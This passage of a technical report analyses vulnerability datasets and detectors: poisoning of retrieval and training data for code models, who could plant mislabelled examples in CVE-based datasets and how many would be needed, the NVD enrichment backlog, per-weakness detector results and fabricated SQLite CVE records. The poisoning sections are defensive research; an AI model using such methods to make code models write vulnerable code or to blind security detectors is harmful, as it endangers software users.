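| Buffer overflow from unchecked copying (CWE-120) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Making a server send unwanted requests (CWE-918) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 68 | 79 | 68 | 25 |

The last column matters because Code Llama often wrote vulnerable code even without poisoning. Poisoning raised its total number of vulnerable answers from 25 to 79, but the effect varied widely by type of weakness. Code injection rose from one task to all ten, while unsafe loading of stored objects rose only from three to five. With five or ten tasks per type, small differences between rows mean little. The false comments mattered much less than the poisoned code, since 77 of Code Llama's answers contained the chosen weakness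 even without them.

Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether each answer was vulnerable. It labeled 68 of Qwen's 85 answers vulnerable, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, using the same rules, labeled all 85 vulnerable, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The attack also depended on the attacker guessing the task. For 50 tasks that the attacker had not anticipated, a poisoned function reached the top three results only eight times, and six of those eight answers were vulnerable.

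Gadey and colleagues tested only code generation. A language-model agent that looks for vulnerabilities may also consult stored examples or CVE records, and a false statement that some pattern is safe could plausibly lead it to dismiss a real flaw, but the experiment doesn't measure this. The effect may differ for detection, because a detector can compare the reference with the suspicious code and may notice a contradiction, whereas a generator uses the reference as code to copy.

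### Who could poison a dataset built from CVE records

People can influence these datasets without breaking into a database. The organisations that write CVE records choose the descriptions, the affected versions and usually the links to the fix. A project's developers write the fix, which determines which functions a dataset builder will label "vulnerable". Any contributor to the project can have their functions labelled "safe" if a later fix changes other functions in the same file. Anyone who republishes a dataset can change any label in their copy.

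Each of these people has limited reach. To poison 2% of Big-Vul, as Li and colleagues did with Devign, an attacker would have to place about 3,800 functions. At two functions per fix, as in the curl case, that would take about 1,900 fixes, and a single organisation that suddenly published so many would attract attention. Someone who republished an altered copy of the whole dataset would avoid this problem, but researchers could compare the copy with the original.

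The number of independent sources also matters. Chromium supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. These make up about 2% of all functions in the dataset, the same share that was poisoned in the CodePoisoner experiment. A single large contributor could therefore poison that much of a dataset, even one that covers hundreds of projects, though there is no sign that anyone at Chromium has done so.

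Several ordinary steps would weaken the poison. Removing duplicates prevents an attacker from repeating one example many times. Combining datasets adds correct examples of the same class, if the other datasets contain any. Giving vulnerable examples extra weight and using a language model with earlier training can also help, as they can against accidental errors. PrimeVul's stricter labelling rules would provide limited help because they check functions labelled "vulnerable" but not those labelled "safe".

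Dilution protects rare vulnerability classes least. If a dataset contains 20 examples of SQL injection, about 20 convincing counterexamples could outweigh them, whether the rest of the dataset has 10,000 functions or a million. The attacker would still need code that a model could not distinguish from real SQL injection, and a way to get it into the dataset labeled "safe".

Poisoning a commercial malware classifier would take many more files because, according to Severi and colleagues, companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train one. Even the 0.1% used in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiment would be 10,000 files out of 10 million, and all of them would have to pass as harmless. An attacker could automate the submissions, but a company could reduce the share of poisoned files by buying data from several suppliers or limiting how many files it takes from one source.

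All of these attacks took place in laboratories, on models that the researchers had trained or set up themselves. The argument that they could happen in practice rests mainly on how companies and researchers collect data. At least one relevant incident occurred outside the laboratory. In 2020, according to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, somebody uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware family to a malware-sharing platform, and antivirus companies classified them as that ransomware although most no longer ran. These files could distort what a classifier learns about the family, but they add false "malicious" labels, which would be more likely to cause false alarms than a blind spot.

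The known tampering with vulnerability catalogues does not closely resemble these experiments either. The operators of CNNVD changed dates, with no known effect on a detector, and nobody has established why someone fabricated the SQLite records of July 2026. The experiments show that planting a blind spot in a working security detector is possible, but there is no confirmed case. Because a successful attempt would be hard to discover, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it has never happened.

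## Missing details in the US database, 2024–2026

A class of weakness can also drop out of training data because nobody filled in the weakness type, even if nobody tampered with the records or mislabeled them. In February 2024 the NVD almost stopped enriching new records, and it has not caught up since. In April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every record and limited the work to certain kinds of software. Whether a record gets a weakness type from the NVD now depends on which product has the flaw.

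### How the backlog grew

The fullest account is *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST. Contract analysts enrich NVD records, and nearly all of them work for one company. A larger firm bought that company in January 2021, making it ineligible for the next contract, which was restricted to small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but the existing contract lapsed in February 2024 with no replacement. NIST signed a new one in May but did not have a fully trained team until November.

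The NVD was also short of money. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, and nothing the year after. The inspector general found that the head of the responsible division had been unwilling to ask for more money. NIST disputes this in a reply printed with the report. It says that the division did ask, and that NIST found about $2.3 million for the database in 2024 and $2 million in 2025 despite a $20 million cut to its laboratories' budget.

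In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300. In November, NIST conceded on its *National Vulnerability Database* page that the promise had been "optimistic". The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in early June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

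NIST was also slow to enrich some urgent records. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, and NIST says it has always put these first. The inspector general checked 226 of them and found that NIST had failed to enrich 34% within one weekday. The inspector general chose that deadline, but NIST has since adopted a similar one for the NVD.

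### What NIST changed in April 2026

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of records:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their addition
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the products that count as critical, including operating systems, web browsers, backup software, and tools for managing networks and user accounts. Some code libraries built into these products also qualify.

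All other new records still appear in the NVD, with the status "Not Scheduled". According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, NIST has no current plan to enrich these records, because the software is out of scope or resources are short. Anyone can ask for an exception by email. The interface researchers use to download the data still calls this status "Deferred", so they might think the details are merely late.

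NIST also moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". It may still enrich some of them under the new criteria, as resources allow.

The main reason was the volume of submissions, which according to NIST rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but a Cisco engineer counted 48,171 new records that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). If the number of new records grows by a third in 2026, to about 64,000, and NIST enriches as many as it did in 2025, about 22,000 would be left without enrichment. NIST says the narrower scope lets it concentrate on the most dangerous flaws while it develops automated tools.

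NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record that somebody later changed, but now does so only if it learns of a change that affects the fields it fills in. If a CNA corrects a version range, as curl did, the NVD's product list may therefore keep the old range.

The number of records without details is easy to overstate. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) counted 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. Most of the drop came in steps of 19,000 to 20,000, probably because NIST was moving the records it deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches, as it had announced. Those records had already been enriched, so the lower count is a better estimate of how many records lack enrichment.

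### What a filter leaves out

Most records never reach a dataset of vulnerable code because they do not link to a code change. *ICVul* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from the 269,509 records in the NVD on 13 November 2024 and dropped those with no links or no weakness type, which left 248,505. It does not report how many of the 21,004 dropped records lacked a weakness type. Of the remaining records, 13,733 linked to a change on GitHub, and 4,723 of these concerned C or C++ code.

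If the 27,000 backlogged records link to changes at the same rate, about 5.5%, a dataset builder could use about 1,500 of them. That is few compared with the 13,733, but nearly all are recent, and a builder who splits data by time needs recent records for the test set.

The losses can also differ between weakness types. In this invented example, buffer overflows and SQL injection each have 500 new records, all with a link to a fix. Priority software accounts for 60% of the buffer overflow records but only 10% of the SQL injection records. The NVD enriches all the priority records, and CNAs supply a weakness type for half of the rest.

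| | Buffer overflow | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 500 | 500 |
| Type from the NVD | 300 | 50 |
| Type from a CNA only | 100 | 225 |
| Left after dropping records without a type | 400 | 275 |

The two classes were equally common, but the filtered dataset has almost one and a half times as many buffer overflows. The percentages are made up, but the direction of the bias is plausible because operating systems and browsers contain a lot of C and C++ code, where buffer overflows occur, while many small web applications fall outside the priority groups.

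Losing records is less harmful than mislabelling them. Missing functions do not teach a model that SQL injection is safe, and 275 examples may be enough. But a shortage can matter if the dataset also contains functions labelled "safe" that a model cannot tell apart from the vulnerable ones. Suppose each class has 300 such counterexamples, and each record supplies one vulnerable function. With all 500 records per class, an ideal classifier puts the chance that a function of this kind is vulnerable at 500/800, or 63%, for both classes. After filtering, the chance is 400/700, or 57%, for buffer overflows and 275/575, or 48%, for SQL injection. At the usual 50% cut-off, the classifier stops flagging SQL injection. With 250 counterexamples in each class, it would still flag both.

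A missing type can also indirectly create wrong labels in datasets that count functions unchanged by a fix as "safe". If a dataset's builder drops one flaw's record because it lacks a type, but keeps another fix made to the same file while that flaw was still there, the vulnerable function can be labeled safe.

Some builders also depend on the tags that NVD analysts give to links. *SecVulEval* (2025) discards any record without a link tagged "Patch". *Beyond the Diff* (2026) follows only links with this tag and describes this as the standard method. Of 404,454 records, it found 30,773 that led to a code change. This filter discards a record without the tag even if a CNA has supplied a weakness type. If only NVD analysts supplied the tags, the example would keep 300 buffer overflows and 50 cases of SQL injection, a ratio of six to one. Lu and colleagues avoided relying on the tags by searching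 the link addresses for "/commit/".

In a test set, the same filters make a blind spot harder to notice. Suppose the set starts with 20 recent SQL injection records, in the same proportions as in the example. Dropping those without a type leaves 11, enough to show that a detector misses the class. Requiring the "Patch" tag leaves two. A detector that finds 80% of SQL injection would miss both about 4% of the time, and one that finds 50% would miss both 25% of the time.

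### Other sources for the missing fields

A "Not Scheduled" record can still have a weakness type, because CNAs and CISA supply them too. CNAs can include one when they publish a record. In May 2024 CISA began Vulnrichment, an enrichment programme that adds weakness types, severity scores and links, and rates how urgently organisations should respond. The NVD has displayed Vulnrichment's types and scores since July 2024, and in November 2024 NIST announced that it would also take in such data from every CNA.

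NIST and CISA barely coordinated. NIST's software required an analyst to complete every field before publishing an enriched record, and it could not record that a field came from another source. So until March 2025, NIST declined to use CISA's data to complete its own records. The inspector general found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task, sometimes through the same contractor, and estimated that NIST had wasted about $200,000. NIST accepted the recommendation to coordinate, though its lawyers objected that CISA had duplicated NIST's work, not the reverse.

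Weakness types also take relatively little time to supply. The inspector general estimated that severity scores and product lists took about 80% of enrichment time, which leaves 20% for weakness types and links together. At that rate, adding only types and tagged links to another 22,000 records would take about as long as fully enriching 4,400. It might take longer in practice, because an analyst has to read the linked material whichever fields are needed. CISA made a similar choice in December 2024, when it stopped compiling product lists, partly because they took so long, but continued to assign weakness types.

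It is unclear how much of the gap these other sources fill. The inspector general found that nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program included severity scores in August 2025, but this is a share of organisations, not of records, and it doesn't cover weakness types. There seems to be no published count of how many recent records have a type from the NVD, CISA or a CNA, and how many have none, either overall or for each class of weakness. The result in the example depends heavily on this breakdown. If CNAs labelled 90% of the SQL injection records outside priority software, 455 SQL injection records would remain, more than the 400 buffer overflows.

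Researchers can already combine the sources, which in the curl case would have supplied the missing weakness type months earlier. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the NVD's weakness type if there is one, and otherwise the CNA's or CISA's. It also shows that the same filter can produce different datasets depending on the download date. Among recent records connected with Project Glasswing, an effort to use advanced AI for cyber defence, 71% had a product list in the NVD on 10 September 2026 and 93% on 28 October.

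### Whether the substitutes are as good

Replacing the NVD's classification with a CNA's changes the data, sometimes for the better. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a flaw that the NVD classified as missing authentication and the CNA as improper authentication, which fitted the evidence better. For CVE-2024-25639, the CNA correctly identified cross-site scripting, and the NVD added command injection. These cases were chosen to illustrate errors, so they do not show which source is more accurate overall.

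Vendors also make mistakes. In Computer Weekly's *Surging CVE disclosures force NIST to shake up workflows* (2026), a security executive said that a flaw in F5's BIG-IP network equipment was listed for five months as a way to crash the device, with a severity score of 8.7. It then turned out to let attackers run their own code, and the score rose to 9.8.

Mixing sources can also split a class, because CNAs can use CWE entries outside the NVD's subset. One source might file a flaw under eval injection (CWE-95) and another might file a similar flaw under its parent, code injection (CWE-94). A builder who groups flaws by exact CWE number would have two small classes instead of one larger one.

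Disagreement is better documented for severity scores. The inspector general had pairs of cybersecurity specialists score 69 vulnerabilities independently, and both members of a pair agreed on every component for only eight. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check each score. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CNAs' scores with the NVD's. Before 2025, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight components, compared with 16% afterwards.

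That improvement is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues counted agreement. If only the CNA had scored a record, they treated the NVD as agreeing. In June 2025 NIST adopted a policy of not scoring records that already had a score, so apparent agreement would have risen even if nobody's judgement had changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may overestimate agreement, but suggest that better descriptions explain the improvement.

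### Effects on models

No published study appears to have traced a detector's errors to the gap in the NVD. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts the components of a severity score from a written description. They tested it separately on each CNA's records, after removing any description that also appeared in the training data. On records from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, its accuracy in predicting whether an attack needs a victim's participation was about 40% below the published figure. Wordfence and the NVD often disagree on this point, so the drop reflects different labelling habits as well as the model's mistakes. The experiment shows that changing the source of the labels can change a model's measured accuracy, but it did not involve weakness types or code.

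Automated enrichment could fill some of the gaps. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) responds to the backlog with a benchmark for predicting severity and weakness type from the description alone. But the benchmark needs known answers, so it can include only records that someone has already enriched. The records that most need a prediction increasingly concern other software, and a model's accuracy on the benchmark may not carry over to them.

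## Which weaknesses detectors miss, 2025–2026

If a dataset has few or mislabeled examples of a weakness, detectors trained on it should do worse on that weakness than on others. Since 2025 several teams have published results by weakness type, and the differences between types are often large. But most of these results measure how well a detector separates vulnerable code from repaired code, and a detector that flags both fails this test without missing the weakness. The samples are also small, and some weaknesses may be hard to detect however many examples a detector is trained on.

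### The long tail

CVEfixes covers 272 weakness types, most of them with few examples, and Big-Vul covers 88. *One-for-All Does Not Work! Enhancing Vulnerability Detection by Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four labels account for 56% of Big-Vul's 10,547 vulnerable functions, and one of the four is the NVD's placeholder for "no information". The other 84 types share about 4,600 functions, an average of 55 each.

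The most common types of weakness in a dataset depend largely on its programming language. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared seven datasets. Memory errors, such as reads and writes outside a buffer, dominate Big-Vul and PrimeVul, which consist mostly of C and C++ code. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection dominate CleanVul and SafeCoder. After all seven datasets were merged, some types were still far more common than others. Even among the weaknesses on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, the merged data had 166 times as many examples of improper input validation (CWE-20) as of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), which had 21.

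The weakness types recorded in these datasets are also often out of date. Li and colleagues compared them with the NVD's entries of 5 December 2024 and found that 43% matched in DiverseVul, 71% in Big-Vul and 75% in PrimeVul. Anyone who uses the original labels to measure recall by type may therefore be grouping vulnerabilities incorrectly.

Rare types of weakness are hard to test for as well as to learn. Yang and colleagues set aside a tenth of Big-Vul for testing, which leaves an average of five or six vulnerable functions for each of the 84 rarer types. A detector that finds 40% of a type's vulnerable functions would still miss all five in a set of five about 8% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the four common labels with all the rest together. CodeBERT, a language model for code, found 38% of the vulnerable functions in the common group and 32% in the rare group.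 With roughly 590 and 460 functions in the two groups, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. So rarity may matter a little on average, though the detector could still miss some of the 84 types entirely.

The same paper reports F1 scores between 0.016 and 0.268 on the less frequent types for LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT, but these scores are poor evidence of a blind spot. F1 falls when a type is rare, even if the detector finds the usual share of it. The scores for the two groups suggest that the researchers counted CodeBERT's nearly 500 false alarms on safe code against each group separately. If they did the same for each type, a detector that found four of a rare type's ten functions and raised 470 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.017, even though its recall of 40% would be slightly above CodeBERT's on the common group.

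The detector built by Yang and colleagues provides a better test, though it was not designed as one. It has 12 smaller models, called experts, each trained to flag one group of related weakness types. In each expert's training data, vulnerable functions from every other group have the same label as safe code. The mislabelling rate r from the first section is therefore 1 for those groups, and an expert that could tell the groups apart would flag none of their functions.

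A separate router model picks two experts for each function. For 64% of the vulnerable functions, it picked at least one expert trained on the right group, and the system found 56% of these. For the other 36%, it picked two experts that had learned to treat the function's group as safe, and the system found only 28%. Recall halved but did not fall to zero as the simple model predicts, probably because the groups resemble one another. For example, a function filed under "no information" may have an ordinary memory error. The wrong labels may not explain the whole drop, because the router may also make most of its mistakes on unusual functions, which are harder for any detector.

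### Results on the 25 most dangerous weaknesses

Li and colleagues built a test set, BenchVul, that avoids the shortage of rare weakness types by including 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each type on MITRE's 2024 list. They selected only functions whose flaw a reader can recognise without seeing other code. Where real examples ran out, one language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) wrote vulnerable and repaired functions, and another (GPT-4o) checked them. Only 21 real examples of hard-coded credentials existed, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable functions of that type must be artificial. The first author reviewed every pair, and seven other researchers checked a sample of 275 and judged 92% of them correct.

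The team also built a training set, TitanVul, from the seven merged datasets. They used language models to discard fixes that did not repair a security flaw and removed anything also in BenchVul, which left 38,863 vulnerable functions with their repairs. They then trained UniXcoder, another language model for code, separately on TitanVul and each of the seven older datasets, and tested every version on BenchVul. Half of BenchVul's functions are vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows five of the eight training sets.

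| Training set | Accuracy on all types | Weakest type | Strongest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitanVul | 0.77 | 0.58 (use after free) | 0.93 (command injection, SQL injection) |
| PrimeVul | 0.64 | 0.48 (making a server send unwanted requests) | 0.76 (null pointer dereference) |
| DiverseVul | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 (incorrect authorization) |
| Big-Vul | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

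(The paper also gives an accuracy of 0.96 on code injection for the TitanVul version, which contradicts its stated maximum of 0.93.)

Chance explains part of the spread in accuracy between types. With 100 functions per type, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.64 is about five percentage points. Even if a detector trained on PrimeVul were equally good at all 25 types, its best and worst measured accuracies could differ by up to about 19 points. The observed gap is 28 points, and its direction fits PrimeVul's contents, which include many memory errors and little web code. For TitanVul the gap is 35 points, also more than chance would produce. For the other three datasets it is 21 points or less, which is not clear evidence of a difference between types.

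Accuracy is also a poor guide to what a detector misses. The version trained on Big-Vul scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because it flagged 87% of the repaired functions as well as 91% of the vulnerable ones. On the 230 pairs written in C and C++, it found 99% of the flaws, while the TitanVul version found only 56%. The TitanVul version was still more accurate, at 0.73 compared with 0.55, because it flagged about 10% of the repaired functions and the Big-Vul version flagged 88%. A detector that scores near 0.50 on one type of weakness therefore can't recognise a repair, but it could be flagging every function of that type or none of them, and only recall for each type would show which.

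### The same detector with different training data

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) tested detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Their test set, VentiVul, has 263 pairs covering 39 weakness types, drawn from 100 Linux kernel and 100 Chromium vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025. They excluded any vulnerability whose record had no weakness type.

The study trained each of two detectors, ReVeal and LineVul, separately on Big-Vul, Devign, ICVul and the artificial programs of Juliet. ReVeal represents a function as a graph of its structure, and LineVul processes it as text.

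| Detector | Training set | Vulnerable functions flagged | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Juliet | 62% | 4.6% |
| ReVeal | Devign | 99% | 0.8% |
| ReVeal | Big-Vul | 24% | 5.3% |
| ReVeal | ICVul | 94% | 0% |
| LineVul | Juliet | 81% | 1.5% |
| LineVul | Devign | 100% | 0% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 35% | 2.3% |
| LineVul | ICVul | 65% | 5.3% |

Lu and Lagaisse also broke down the results in the last column for the five most common weakness types. ReVeal trained on Big-Vul was right on 14% of the pairs with out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and 11% of those with null pointer dereferences (CWE-476). LineVul trained on ICVul was right on 11% of the out-of-bounds write pairs and 18% of the pairs under CWE-472, which covers data that a program wrongly assumes an outsider can't change. Several of the eight combinations got no pairs right for any of the five types.

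There are too few pairs of each type to confirm the apparent pattern that the same detector misses different types depending on its training set. The 18.18% rate for CWE-472 means two pairs out of 11, or perhaps four out of 22. If a detector gets 5% of all pairs right, it has a better than even chance of getting none right in a type with 11 pairs. The zeros are even weaker evidence. ReVeal trained on ICVul and LineVul trained on Devign got no pair right in the whole test, so they were bound to score zero on every type. They failed because they flagged nearly everything, including the repairs, along with 94% and 100% of the vulnerable functions, respectively.

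The comparison between the two projects is much stronger evidence of a blind spot. LineVul trained on Big-Vul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76 of the 100 Chromium vulnerabilities and for none of the 100 Linux ones. Trained on ICVul, it did so for 50 Chromium vulnerabilities and 96 Linux ones. The Big-Vul version's overall rate of 38% does not reveal that it missed every Linux vulnerability. Big-Vul draws heavily on Chromium, which may be part of the reason. The training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because ReVeal trained on the same dataset judged 5% of the Linux pairs correctly, so it must have flagged some Linux flaws.

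Lu and Lagaisse also tested four freely available language models without training them further. None judged more than 6% of the pairs correctly. Results also varied by type of weakness, and different models did best on out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes. All four models were released before May 2025, have at most 32 billion parameters, and received one function at a time, so these results provide little evidence of how well larger models would do if they could search a whole project.

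### Too few examples, or harder flaws

A detector may do badly on a type of weakness because its training data has too few examples or because the type is hard to recognise. On BenchVul, accuracy did not closely follow how rare a type was. Li and colleagues list command injection (CWE-77) among the types that datasets rarely include, yet the TitanVul version reached 0.93 accuracy on it. That version did worst on use after free, a common flaw in C and C++ programs.

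Command injection (CWE-77) may be less isolated than its count suggests, because CWE has a separate entry for a special case of it, operating system command injection (CWE-78), and code of the two kinds can look the same. As the first section showed, a class that resembles another can benefit from the other's labels. To recognise use after free, by contrast, a model must connect the freeing of memory with its later use, and the two may be far apart in the code.

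Adding examples of a rare type should separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues added 100 artificial vulnerable functions of each of the 25 types to TitanVul. UniXcoder's accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.87 overall, and from 0.60 to 0.83 on hard-coded credentials, the rarest type. The overall accuracy and F1 scores imply that recall rose from about 71% to 89%, while the share of repaired functions flagged fell slightly. The 23-point gain on hard-coded credentials is well beyond chance and looks like strong evidence that scarcity was the problem.

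However, the same method produced both the new training functions and the artificial part of the test set. No function was in both, but the two sets may share stylistic patterns that real code lacks. One of the method's models also adds comments to the repaired code that explain the flaw and the fix. Unless the researchers removed these comments, a detector could recognise a repair by reading them. Either shortcut would raise scores most for hard-coded credentials, because more than half of the test functions for that type are artificial. Separate results for the real and artificial functions would show how much of the gain carries over to real code.

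Adding real data without checking it helped much less. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul was 0.65 when trained on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, and 0.77 when trained on the smaller TitanVul.

Other evidence points to the difficulty of the code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *It Only Gets Worse* that detectors often judged one function correctly but missed a nearly identical one with the same weakness type. They simplified 100 real vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones in four ways, such as removing calls to outside functions or replacing values computed at run time with fixed ones. They used the same detectors throughout, so any change in recall had to come from the code under test.

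LineVul found two of the 100 vulnerable functions in their original form and 37 after the researchers removed the outside calls. The four detectors that did not build on an existing language model gained only one to eight points, depending on the change. Whether a detector finds a flaw can therefore depend on features unrelated to the weakness type. These results do not rule out scarcity as the cause, because the training data may contain few flaws that involve an outside call.

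Wang and colleagues also give accuracies for seven detectors across 28 types. Two detectors scored 0.000 on missing authorization (CWE-862) and 0.500 on cross-site scripting. LineVul scored 1.000 on seven of its ten types, including improper access control (CWE-284). The 28 types had 4,591 vulnerable and 6,732 safe samples in total, but the results table does not list how many each type had. So many round scores suggest that some types had only a handful of samples. If so, the zeros and perfect scores mean little. The results for operating system command injection (CWE-78) are more convincing. All six detectors tested on it scored between 0.375 and 0.850, though these accuracies may reflect false alarms as well as missed vulnerabilities.

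### Language-model agents and missing protections

A language-model agent can look for evidence outside the function it has to judge. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) built a system in which one model suggests a possible flaw and a smaller model searches the project's files for evidence. They tested it on 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions covering 48 weakness types. The system judged 42 pairs correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the main model, 34 with GLM-4.7, and 30 with GPT-5.2. Without access to the rest of the project, the same models judged between 19 and 26 pairs correctly.

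Sun and Meng found that the agents did best on weaknesses where untrusted data flows into a dangerous operation, and worst on those where a protection is missing. Their percentages are based on small numbers of pairs. Readers can calculate the number of access-control pairs from that group's percentages and the sizes of the larger groups.

| Weakness type | Pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
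| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 13 | 9 with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 7 | 5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 7 | 3 or 4, depending on the model |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 7 | 1 or 2, depending on the model |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 5 | 0 or 1, depending on the model |

The 69% rate for cross-site scripting comes from 13 pairs, and the 0–20% rates for access control come from only five. A system that gets 42% of all pairs right would get at most one of five right about 30% of the time, so the access control result could easily be chance. Sun and Meng advise caution because the groups are small.

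The distinction between the two kinds of flaw is also unclear. Sun and Meng list inadequate output encoding as an example of a missing protection, but it is the usual cause of cross-site scripting, which they count among the easy-to-find flaws.

One of their examples, CVE-2021-43781, shows why missing protections could be hard to detect. The flaw is in a Python package for managing draft records, where a function called `publish` checks that the user has permission to publish before it publishes a draft. This check looks sufficient, but the function does not specify which draft the user wants to publish. The permission system therefore checks only whether the user may publish in general, which every user may do by default. The agent found the flaw by reading other files, where similar functions for editing and deleting drafts do specify the draft.

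More labelled examples of such functions would not have resolved this case, because the rule the function breaks is written elsewhere in the project. Risse and colleagues found the same problem in function-level datasets.

BenchVul avoids this difficulty by including only flaws that a reader can recognise within one function. This may explain why UniXcoder, trained on DiverseVul, did better on incorrect authorization than on any other type in that test. The two tests differ on how hard access control flaws are to detect, partly because they contain different kinds of these flaws.

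Sun and Meng did not train the three main models on a vulnerability dataset, so a shortage of examples in PrimeVul or Big-Vul can't directly explain the models' mistakes. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of code and text, which probably included far more about cross-site scripting than about the permission rules of particular projects. Nobody outside the companies that trained them can count those examples, so the results can't show whether the agents missed weaknesses because examples were scarce or because the weaknesses are hard to detect.

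Models also score low on these pairs for different reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2 called both versions vulnerable in 38 pairs and both safe in 13. GPT-5.2 called both vulnerable in 23 and both safe in 42. GPT-5.2's more common error is more dangerous for an administrator worried about missing a flaw, but a paired test counts both kinds as failures.

Sun and Meng found that between 32% and 55% of the agents' correct flags came with a wrong explanation. They had another language model compare each explanation with the documented flaw, and two human experts agreed with its judgement in 94% and 96% of a sample of 50. The agents often cited insufficient input validation, whatever the real flaw was. An agent that flags most functions for this reason would have high recall on access control flaws without being able to recognise one.

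### Tests that require a working attack

In some newer benchmarks, such as CyberGym and SEC-bench, an agent can show that it has found a flaw by supplying an input that makes the vulnerable program fail. The benchmark runs the program on that input before and after the repair, usually with a tool that stops it at the first invalid memory access. If the input stops only the old version, the agent has very probably triggered the flaw. These benchmarks don't label functions, so a harmless function that a developer edited in the same commit as the repair can't be counted as a vulnerability.

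The curl flaw from the first section suits this method, because the checking tool would detect the out-of-bounds read even if curl did not crash. The method does not suit the draft-publishing flaw, because the program runs normally and returns a valid result when one user publishes another user's draft. A test would have to create two users and a draft, have the wrong user try to publish it, and check that the application refuses. Somebody has to write that check separately for each application.

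A benchmark that relies on crashes will contain many memory errors and few missing permission checks, however common each is among real vulnerabilities. For example, suppose there are 100 flaws of each kind, and the benchmark's builders can reproduce 60 of the memory errors and 10 of the missing checks. Detector A finds 80% of memory errors and 10% of missing checks, while detector B finds 60% of both.

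| | Recall on all 200 flaws | Recall on the 70 in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 45% | 70% |
| Detector B | 60% | 60% |

B finds more flaws, but A scores higher on the benchmark. Wrong labels caused the same reversal in the first section; here it happens even though every case in the benchmark is a real vulnerability.

Benchmarks can test for attacks that don't cause a crash. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack web applications and checks whether they achieved a particular result, such as reading the database or logging in as an administrator. The benchmark can therefore include access-control flaws, but only where its builders have prepared a running application and a check for the result. Flaws that need unusual equipment or a long series of steps are likely to be left out.

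Ordinary datasets also select their cases. Sun and Meng accepted only fixes that changed existing functions, so they excluded any flaw that developers repaired by adding a new function. Adding a function is one natural way to supply a missing permission check. Their 100 pairs may therefore contain fewer and less typical examples of the weaknesses on which the agents did worst.

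## The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026

For four days in July 2026, the CVE list contained records of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine. Security.NL, a Dutch news site, notes that SQLite has billions of installations in phones, browsers, televisions and operating systems. Before MITRE withdrew the records, a US agency, a large Linux vendor and a national security centre had each rated or repeated at least one of them.

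### From publication to withdrawal

The best-documented record is CVE-2026-51302. MITRE reserved the number on 7 June and published the record on 27 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) preserves the original, which has a one-paragraph description and lists the vendor, product, version and weakness type as "n/a". According to the description, SQLite 3.41 had a use-after-free flaw that a remote attacker might exploit to run code. Its two links are to a SQLite source file and to an advisory in a new GitHub repository under the account "programmervuln".

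Other databases copied the record within an hour. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre first listed it at 15:41 UTC, according to the change log in NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). An import account at the Linux vendor Red Hat opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), at 16:01, and the NVD's copy appeared at 16:17. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also republished the text in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026).

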